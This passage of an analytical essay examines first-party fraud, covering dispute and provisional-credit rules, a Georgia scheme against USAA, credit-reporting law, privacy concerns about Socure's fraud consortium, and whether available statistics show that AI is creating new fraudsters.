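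The bank also can't delay investigating until a customer it suspects visits a branch, files a police report, gets an affidavit notarised or contacts the shop. A consortium's members couldn't agree among themselves to give customers less protection either, because, according to National Law Review, CFPB guidance bars banks from relying on private network rules that do so.

If a bank investigates for more than ten business days, it normally has to put the money back in the customer's account as provisional credit, and she can also spend all of that credit. The bank may withhold up to $50 from the credit if it has reason to believe an unauthorised transfer took place. Biometric Update mentions longer holds for high-risk users as one use of Socure's score, but a bank cannot apply such a hold to provisional credit.

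This makes a false debit card claim more dangerous for the bank than a false credit card claim, because a debit card customer can leave with the money rather than just withhold payment.

The best lawful use of a score is to resolve claims faster. A bank can pay low-risk claims at once and assign its investigators to the suspicious ones, so that they finish before the provisional credit is due. They have 20 business days if the account was opened within the past 30 days. Socure advertises real-time alerts to address "exploitation" of the ten-day window.

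### The USAA case

A federal case in Georgia shows how people exploit these rules. FOX 5 Atlanta's *19 plead guilty in Georgia $1M USAA, Navy Federal fraud scheme* (2026) reported on 2 December that nineteen people had pleaded guilty to taking part in two schemes against USAA Federal Savings Bank and Navy Federal Credit Union, and that another suspect was still at large.

WSB-TV's *19 Georgia residents admit roles in schemes that cost banks* (2026) describes the USAA scheme. Organisers recruited account holders, who handed over their online banking logins. Members of the group moved cash in and out of the accounts, then told USAA that the transactions were unauthorised. USAA issued provisional credits, and the group withdrew or transferred the money before the bank's investigators finished. PYMNTS cites the case to show how a bank can catch a false dispute and still lose the money.

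In the Navy Federal scheme, one organiser used invented jobs, incomes and vehicles to get car loans, and sent the money to his own company. The two institutions together lost $1,020,882. WSB-TV doesn't say how much of that came from the false disputes.

A consortium might not have helped USAA much, because it joins records by person and this group spread its claims over many people, each of whom may have complained to only one bank. USAA would have had a better chance of finding the group by looking for shared devices, or for accounts that sent money to the same place. Shared records work best against someone like Betsy, who does everything under one name.

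The USAA scheme also took place earlier than the date of the case suggests. It ran from August 2021 to May 2022 and ended six months before ChatGPT came out, so it isn't evidence that AI has produced new offenders.

In 2019 USAA agreed to pay $12 million in restitution and a $3.5 million fine, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Settles with USAA Federal Savings Bank*. Among other violations, the bureau found that USAA had failed to reasonably investigate errors that customers reported. A bank that investigates too little can pay false claims and also refuse valid ones. If the bank belonged to a consortium, those refusals could harm honest customers elsewhere too.

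### When credit-reporting law applies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see and dispute certain records that companies keep about them. It generally applies when a company assembles information about consumers for others to use in deciding who qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar. Whether it covers a fraud consortium depends on what the consortium collects and how members use it. The act is probably much more likely to apply when a bank refuses somebody an account because of a shared score than when it uses the score to decide which disputes to investigate first.

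Some shared banking records clearly fall under it. USAA sends information about checking and savings accounts to Early Warning Services, a specialty consumer reporting agency. USAA's *Deposits Consumer Dispute Request Form* lets customers challenge that information, and the bank promises to reply within 30 days and to notify the agency if it finds a mistake.

Socure wrote in 2023 that its consortium receives data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. The act lets banks share customer information to prevent fraud without offering customers the usual chance to opt out. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may also apply, since the same data can fall under both laws.

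A right to dispute a record may not help much when the facts are contested. In April 2026, a federal court in Richmond dismissed credit-reporting claims by a man who said USAA had wrongly reported a loan whose funds had been lost to fraud. The court held that whether he still owed the money was a legal dispute, not something anybody could "objectively and readily" verify (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). This is only one ruling about a debt, but a customer labelled a first-party fraudster might face a similar difficulty, because no bank can look up whether she lied.

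Honest victims can rely on several of these laws at once. Orrick's *District court narrows consumer's fraud claims against credit union* (2026) describes a woman in Maine who said a scammer had persuaded her to install remote-access software and then moved money between her accounts. She sued her credit union under the laws on electronic transfers, credit billing and credit reporting, and in January 2026 the judge let only part of the case continue.

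### The privacy objection

The main objection to these consortiums is that they collect information about a great many people to catch a few. Most of the 140 million people in Socure's records have presumably never made a false claim. Their banks decided to share their disputes, returned payments and account closures. Many of these customers have probably never heard of Socure, so they are unlikely to ask what it holds about them.

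A mistake also does more harm when companies share it. If one bank wrongly decides that a customer lied, she can normally go to another bank, but in a consortium the next bank may see the same label. These mistakes may fall more heavily on people who are short of money. Socure's example of a good customer has accounts at three banks and two returned payments in a year. Somebody who often runs out of money before payday will have more returned payments than that without deceiving anybody.

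Snir replied in American Banker that the score is "never a black or white list". He said Socure doesn't encourage banks to turn people away or close their accounts because of a high score, and that banks should watch these customers closely instead. Members argue that no company can see this kind of fraud alone. Mandy Goettelman of Green Dot, a founding member, said sharing gives the bank "unprecedented visibility into potential fraud risks" and helps it protect its customers.

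Goettelman's point is sound, as Betsy's five claims show. Honest customers also gain if a good record gets their refunds approved immediately. Snir's point is weaker, because Socure doesn't control what members do with a score. Biometric Update also reports that Socure's product can be used to reject high-risk transactions, which is harsher than he suggests.

Neither reply deals with customers who are wrongly labeled and don't know it. Socure argued in 2023 that a standard definition of first-party fraud would let people dispute an earlier report, or repay the debt and have the report removed. Someone would first have to tell them that the report exists.

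## Does the evidence show new offenders?

To show that AI is creating new fraudsters, Socure would have to count the people who commit fraud. Most fraud statistics measure cases, accounts or dollars instead, and any of these can rise while the number of fraudsters stays the same.

### Three ways for fraud to grow

The number of fraudulent acts in a year equals

offenders × businesses per offender × acts per business

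where the last two terms are averages. If 1,000 people each defraud two businesses and cheat each one 1.5 times on average, they commit 3,000 acts. The total could reach 4,500 the next year in several ways.

| What changes | Offenders | Businesses per offender | Acts per business | Total acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| More people cheat | 1,500 | 2 | 1.5 | 4,500 |
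| Each person cheats more businesses | 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 4,500 |
| Each person cheats the same businesses more often | 1,000 | 2 | 2.25 | 4,500 |

Only the rise to 1,500 offenders means that new people have started to cheat. In practice, all three numbers may change at once. For example, 10% more offenders, 20% more businesses per offender and 14% more acts per business would also raise the total by about half.

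Even a count of offenders doesn't show how many are new, because some people also stop. If 200 of the original 1,000 stop, the next year's 1,500 must include 700 people who weren't cheating the year before. Some of those 700 may have cheated in earlier years, so they may not all be new offenders.

Beginners also lower the average number of businesses per offender, because somebody who has just started has probably cheated only one. If 500 beginners join the original 1,000 offenders, who carry on as before, the average falls from 2 to about 1.7. For it to rise to 2.5, the original offenders would have to go from two businesses each to an average of 3.25. So if Socure found that the average offender is targeting more businesses, that finding is mostly about experienced offenders, and it counts slightly against the idea that many beginners have arrived.

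AI could even reduce the number of offenders. *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026), a report by the credit bureau TransUnion, describes a fraud ring that once needed ten people to coordinate loan applications. TransUnion argues that one person can now do the same work with AI-generated identities and an AI agent that fills in forms. This is an illustration, not a documented case, and it concerns organised identity fraud. But if TransUnion is right, a fraud total that includes both rings and ordinary customers could rise while fewer people commit fraud.

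### When more companies share their records

As more businesses join Socure's consortium, its records show more of each offender's victims. If someone defrauds four businesses a year, the records show two victims when two of those businesses are members and three when three are, even though the offender's behavior hasn't changed.

Growing membership can also make existing offenders look new. If 1,000 people each cheat one business, about 500 of them will be in the shared records when half of businesses are members, and about 750 when three quarters are. An analyst could easily mistake the extra 250 for beginners because they are appearing in the records for the first time, even if some have been cheating for ten years.

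The same problem affects Socure's July 2025 finding that 15% of consumers who disputed a transaction had done so at two or more institutions within a year. For example, if half of all institutions were members at the time and nobody disputed at more than two, Socure would have missed many of the second disputes, and the true share would have been about 35%. If membership then grew to three quarters and customers behaved as before, Socure's figure would rise from 15% to 24%.

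Socure's actual coverage has probably changed a lot. In July 2025 it claimed to cover 65% of US adults and aimed to cover all or nearly all of them by the end of that year, according to American Banker. By August 2026 Griffin described a consortium that included "buy now, pay later" lenders and gaming companies as well as banks and fintechs. Some of these industries may have taken part early on, since Socure had already named sports betting companies in 2024. But if Socure came close to its coverage goal, it would find more offenders and more businesses per offender in 2026 than in 2025 even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

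A count limited to companies that were members throughout would still miss fraud at other companies, but its trend would be informative if the missing part stayed about the same size.

### Detection, new accounts and misread identities

Businesses are also getting better at catching fraud. In a survey by Alloy, which sells fraud prevention to banks and fintechs, 82% of organisations said they had invested more in AI-driven tools. If businesses used to catch 40% of 3,000 fraudulent acts and now catch 60%, recorded cases rise from 1,200 to 1,800 with no change in the number of acts. Relabelling old types of case as first-party fraud also raises the first-party count without any increase in fraud.

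In the same survey, 91% of decision-makers said that criminals were committing more financial crimes with AI. They see a lot of fraud, so their opinion has some value, but they rarely see which tools a customer used. Seguin reports in *What's driving fraud in 2026?*, an article for Alloy about the survey, that 67% of respondents had seen fraud attempts increase over the past year. That figure counts organisations, so a bank where attempts rose by 1% counts the same as one where they doubled.

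Honest disputes can also increase. Sift's *Q4 2025 Digital Trust Index* (2025), a report by another fraud-prevention company, found that a growing share of disputes came from ordinary frustrations, with 18% due to delayed refunds and 17% to missing or late deliveries. A company that uses refused disputes as a proxy for fraud, as Socure did in 2023, could record more fraud just because more parcels were late or missing.

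Fraud may also be rising because people have more accounts to misuse. LexisNexis Risk Solutions analysed 12% more transactions in 2025 than in 2024 and reported double-digit growth in new accounts. If customers always abuse 1% of accounts and the number of accounts grows by 12%, cases also grow by 12%. Some of those cases may involve people who have never cheated before, but the cause would be easier access to online accounts and credit. The World Economic Forum (2025) links rising fraud in the Middle East and Africa to digital banking and shopping that have grown faster than reliable identity systems.

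In an Experian survey covered by Help Net Security's *AI is making fraud harder to spot and identity harder to prove*, AI chatbots made up 27% of the account openings that consumers reported, up from 16% in 2025. Sift lists app subscriptions among the purchases that customers dispute most. AI could therefore increase disputes just by adding subscriptions that people forget they have.

Misread identities are a more serious problem for counting offenders. Seguin warns that some apparent first-party fraud may involve synthetic identities, or schemes that combine several kinds of fraud. If one professional fraudster borrows under 50 synthetic identities and the lender mistakes each for a real customer who didn't repay, it will record 50 first-party offenders instead of one fraudster. The FR's *Inside Alloy’s 2026 State of Fraud report* also says that AI makes it harder to tell a dishonest customer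 from someone posing as a legitimate one.

Companies also make the opposite mistake, labelling first-party fraud as third-party. By Socure's own estimate, this happened in 30% of the cases its customers labelled as third-party fraud in 2023. Nobody has published enough to show which mistake is now more common, so it's unclear whether mislabelling makes first-party fraud look more or less widespread than it is.

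### What other companies measured

Several other companies have published figures that seem relevant to Socure's claim. The most detailed are in *First-Party Fraud Rises Amidst Economic Pressures* (2026), a release from the credit bureau Equifax Canada. The table compares its main results with three other measures.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | First-party fraud as a share of the fraud that businesses classified and reported | 35.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |
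| Equifax Canada | First-party fraud rate in banking and deposits | 0.51% (Q4 2024) | 0.68% (Q4 2025) |
| Equifax Canada | Falsified financial information as a share of those first-party cases | 1.5% (Q4 2024) | 21% (Q4 2025) |
| TransUnion | Suspected digital fraud of every kind as a share of transactions | Higher in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 3.8% (2025) |
| PYMNTS | False claims as a share of fraud dollars | About half the later share | 4.5% (2026) |

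None of these measures counts people.

### Falsified finances in Canada

Equifax Canada's results fit the AI explanation best, because a chatbot or image generator can help an applicant fake a payslip. The breakdown below converts Equifax's rates into cases per 100,000 applications, assuming that all the rates are shares of applications and that the categories don't overlap.

| Banking and deposits, per 100,000 applications | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 | Change |
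|---|---|---|---|
| First-party: falsified financial information | 8 | 143 | +135 |
| First-party: account abuse | 71 | 163 | +92 |
| First-party: everything else | 431 | 374 | −57 |
| **All first-party fraud** | 510 | 680 | +170 |
| **Third-party fraud** | 450 | 320 | −130 |
| **Both** | 960 | 1,000 | +40 |

First-party fraud rose by a third, while total fraud rose by only about 4%. Up to 130 of the 170 additional first-party cases could be ones that a bank would have labelled as third-party fraud a year earlier. Alternatively, the number of dishonest customers may have risen while the number of impostors fell.

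Cases of falsified financial information rose about nineteen-fold. AI could have caused some of that increase, but a new detection tool or a new category probably contributed, because the rise is so steep and starts from so few cases. Carl Davies, who heads Equifax Canada's fraud business, says in the release that AI-based technology "helps to detect falsified documents". So AI may have helped applicants fake their finances, helped lenders detect the fakes, or both.

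Equifax Canada reports that mortgage application fraud fell by 12.5% and car loan fraud by 19.4%. Mortgage lenders usually ask for proof of income, so if easy forgery were the main cause, mortgage fraud should have risen too. This is evidence against a general wave of AI forgery, but it isn't very strong, because the rates cover all kinds of application fraud and lenders may have missed the best fakes.

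The pattern is different again for credit cards, where first-party fraud rose from 0.08% to 0.15% and applications with contradictory or mismatched data account for nearly all of the increase. Somebody who uses AI carefully should produce fewer contradictions. Mismatches could come from crude lies, honest mistakes or lenders comparing more records.

The 31% national rise in first-party fraud that Equifax Canada reports still deserves some weight. The company works with data from many Canadian lenders, and its figures are rates, so growth in applications alone can't explain the rise. But one person who lies to ten banks adds ten cases, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean there are more offenders. Equifax Canada also sells fraud detection and runs its own consortium, so it has much the same interest as Socure in reporting a growing problem.

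### Why a rising share need not mean more fraud

LexisNexis measures first-party fraud as a share of reported fraud, so the figure can rise because other kinds of fraud fall. For example, a business might record 36 first-party cases and 64 others in one year. If the others fall to 58 the next year and first-party cases stay at 36, the first-party share rises from 36% to 38.3%.

That probably isn't what happened in 2025, since overall fraud rose too. FF News' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) reports that LexisNexis found an 8% rise in the global fraud rate. Combined with a first-party share about 7% larger, that implies roughly 15% more first-party fraud per transaction. This estimate is rough because the first-party share comes from cases that businesses reported, whereas LexisNexis calculates the overall rate from fraud attempts it identifies in near real time.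 LexisNexis blames cost-of-living pressures for part of the overall rise.

The earlier jump, from 15% to 36% in a single year, is harder to trust. According to Biometric Update's *Spike in first party fraud could presage raging storm of generative AI*, overall fraud was flattening at the time. If the total was flat, first-party cases rose 2.4-fold while all other fraud fell by a quarter. A change in how businesses labelled cases, or in which businesses reported them, seems more likely than so many customers turning dishonest at once. LexisNexis wrote of "a coming storm powered by AI", which suggests it didn't think AI had already caused the jump.

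The share of reported fraud involving synthetic identities was equally unstable. It rose eightfold in 2025, to 11%, and reached 48.3% in Latin America. Categories whose shares change this much in a year are a poor guide to small changes in how many customers cheat, though criminals may have changed tactics that fast.

PYMNTS's figure also depends on the size of each claim. The share of fraud dollars could double because customers made twice as many false claims, because the average claim doubled from, say, $100 to $200, because losses to other fraud halved, or because of some mixture of these. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports that a 2026 study by Javelin Strategy & Research found stable losses from identity fraud and lower losses from scams. If PYMNTS's respondents had a similar year, part of the doubling came from a smaller total.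 A fall in total losses large enough to explain all of it would be surprising, so false claims probably did cost more, but the figure doesn't establish whether more people made them.

### Falling rates and missing customers

TransUnion's measure would miss most first-party fraud because it is based on device risk indicators, which a customer who uses her own phone to lie about a coat is unlikely to trigger. So although TransUnion's 3.8% is the lowest rate in an analysis that goes back to 2022, AI could still be expanding this kind of fraud.

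The measure also includes more than fraud. TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) counts a transaction if a business refuses it or later judges it fraudulent or in violation of company policy. A shop can therefore raise or lower the rate by tightening or relaxing its policy.

TransUnion warns that a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less crime. Businesses may be letting medium-risk transactions through as volumes grow, and criminals may be evading detection or targeting consumers directly. Larger volumes can also lower the rate, but they don't fully explain the decline, because the number of suspected cases fell too. Among transactions involving US consumers, the number fell by 41% in retail and 23% in financial services between 2024 and 2025.

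Account creation was an exception. Worldwide, businesses suspected fraud in 8.3% of attempts to open an account, 18% more than the year before. TransUnion attributes this to people using altered, stolen, fake or synthetic identities, so these cases mostly involve impostors.

British figures also point to impostors. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that companies filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that part of the year. Account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. AI may well have helped, but fraud can evidently reach a record without a large rise in the number of dishonest customers.

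EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026) reports an October 2026 TransUnion finding that 81% of suspected cases in the first half of the year involved people who already had a relationship with the business. An existing customer may be a first-time offender or the victim of a thief who has taken over the account, so this figure does not establish how many offenders are new.

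### Timing, forecasts and surveys

If AI creates offenders, first-party fraud should rise after the tools spread. Experian's *First-Party Fraud Is Rising Again* (2026) finds that first-party fraud in business loans was fairly stable from late 2022 to early 2024 and has risen steadily since the middle of 2024. The rise began about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. Perhaps people needed time to learn the tools, or the tools needed to improve. But with a delay that long, many other things could have caused the rise, and Experian notes that this kind of fraud at first resembles ordinary trouble with repayment.

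Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Visa projected that first-party fraud in card payments worldwide would grow about 8% a year, from 30.6 million cases in 2025 to 38.2 million in 2028, with the average loss staying near $127. Biometric Update's *Socure consortium hits milestones in tackling first party fraud problem* cites a projection of 337 million first-party cases by 2026, eleven times Visa's figure for 2025. Sift gives the same 337 million as the number of all chargebacks worldwide, so the first-party figure is probably a chargeback forecast mislabeled as fraud.

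Surveys come closer to counting offenders because people report their own behavior in them. Visa reports that 10% to 16% of consumers admit to disputing transactions they made, and Sift found that 16% admit to filing a false fraud claim. In 2024, Datos Insights put deliberate false disputes at 11%. The companies asked different people different questions, so these figures are not evidence of a rise from 11% to 16%.

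Converting a survey percentage into a number of people can also mislead. Biometric Update's *Socure 40M Americans committed first party fraud over the holiday season* gives a figure of 40 million for the end of 2024. Socure's survey percentage was 13%, which is about 34 million of the 258 million adults in the 2020 census. Population growth since then is too small to account for the difference.

SentiLink (2026), which sells fraud detection and studied 170 million applications, also believes that new people are turning to first-party fraud. It blames social media content for "recruiting a new generation" of fraudsters. A video that explains how to get a fraudulent refund could turn an honest viewer into an offender without AI, so even good evidence of new offenders wouldn't show that AI had created them.

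### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow the same companies for several years before and after generative AI became common. For each year, the researchers would take every customer with no recorded fraud in the previous five years and calculate the rate of first offences, such as 20 per 10,000 customers.

Some people commit fraud for the first time every year, including 18-year-olds who have just opened their first account. The claim that AI creates new fraudsters therefore implies that the rate of first-time offending has risen, and testing it requires measuring that rate. Tracking known offenders at the same companies would show how much of any growth in fraud came from offenders targeting more businesses or committing more acts at each one.

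The researchers would also need to apply one definition of fraud to the whole period. Investigators could review a random sample of old and new cases without knowing their dates, which would show whether companies had become quicker to call a customer dishonest. They would have to confirm that each offender used their own identity, so that cases involving stolen and synthetic identities aren't counted.

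Evidence of AI use could come from fake photographs and payslips customers submitted, or from a confidential survey asking offenders which tools they used. Software misses many fakes and people don't always confess, so using both would be sensible.

Showing that AI was the cause requires a comparison group. Some shops accept a photograph as proof of damage, while others require the customer to send the goods back. AI helps much more with false claims to shops that accept photographs. Suppose first offences per 10,000 customers changed as follows.

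| Proof of damage the shop requires | Before AI tools | After AI tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| The returned goods | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 4 | **+4** |

Inflation, social media and easy refunds would affect both groups and could explain the rise of six. The additional four would be a reasonable estimate of AI's effect if the two groups of shops would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers should assign customers to groups by where they shopped before the tools appeared, since dishonest people may seek out shops that accept photographs. They should also count a first offence at any company in the study. Otherwise, someone who switched from claiming that parcels never arrived to faking damage would look like a new offender.

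First offences are rare, so the study would have to be large. The researchers would need about 215,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 24 first offences per 10,000 customers from 20, at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing changes over time would require more customers. A single shop might struggle to find that many, but Socure's records cover at least 140 million people.

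### How Socure's October findings compare

Better coverage alone could explain the finding that offenders target more businesses. Even if the increase also appeared among long-standing members, it could come from the same people cheating more companies.

Using a genuine identity doesn't show that an offender is new either, since people who have made false claims for twenty years also have genuine identities.

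The remaining claim, that AI may be creating new fraudsters, depends on how many people committed fraud for the first time and what they would have done without AI. The findings Singal summarises include neither of these and have no comparison group, so they don't establish that AI has created new offenders. The findings don't count against the claim either, because none of the other companies' measures could have detected a modest rise in first-time offenders.

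Socure could test part of the claim with records it already holds. Its 2023 study covered a group of fintechs from 2019 to 2021. Socure could apply the same definition to those fintechs for 2023–2025 and publish the rate of first offences for both periods. It should report 2019 separately, because pandemic relief payments created unusual opportunities for fraud later in the first period. If the rate had risen well above its 2019 level, a large increase in new offenders would be much easier to believe, though Socure would still need a comparison group to attribute it to AI.
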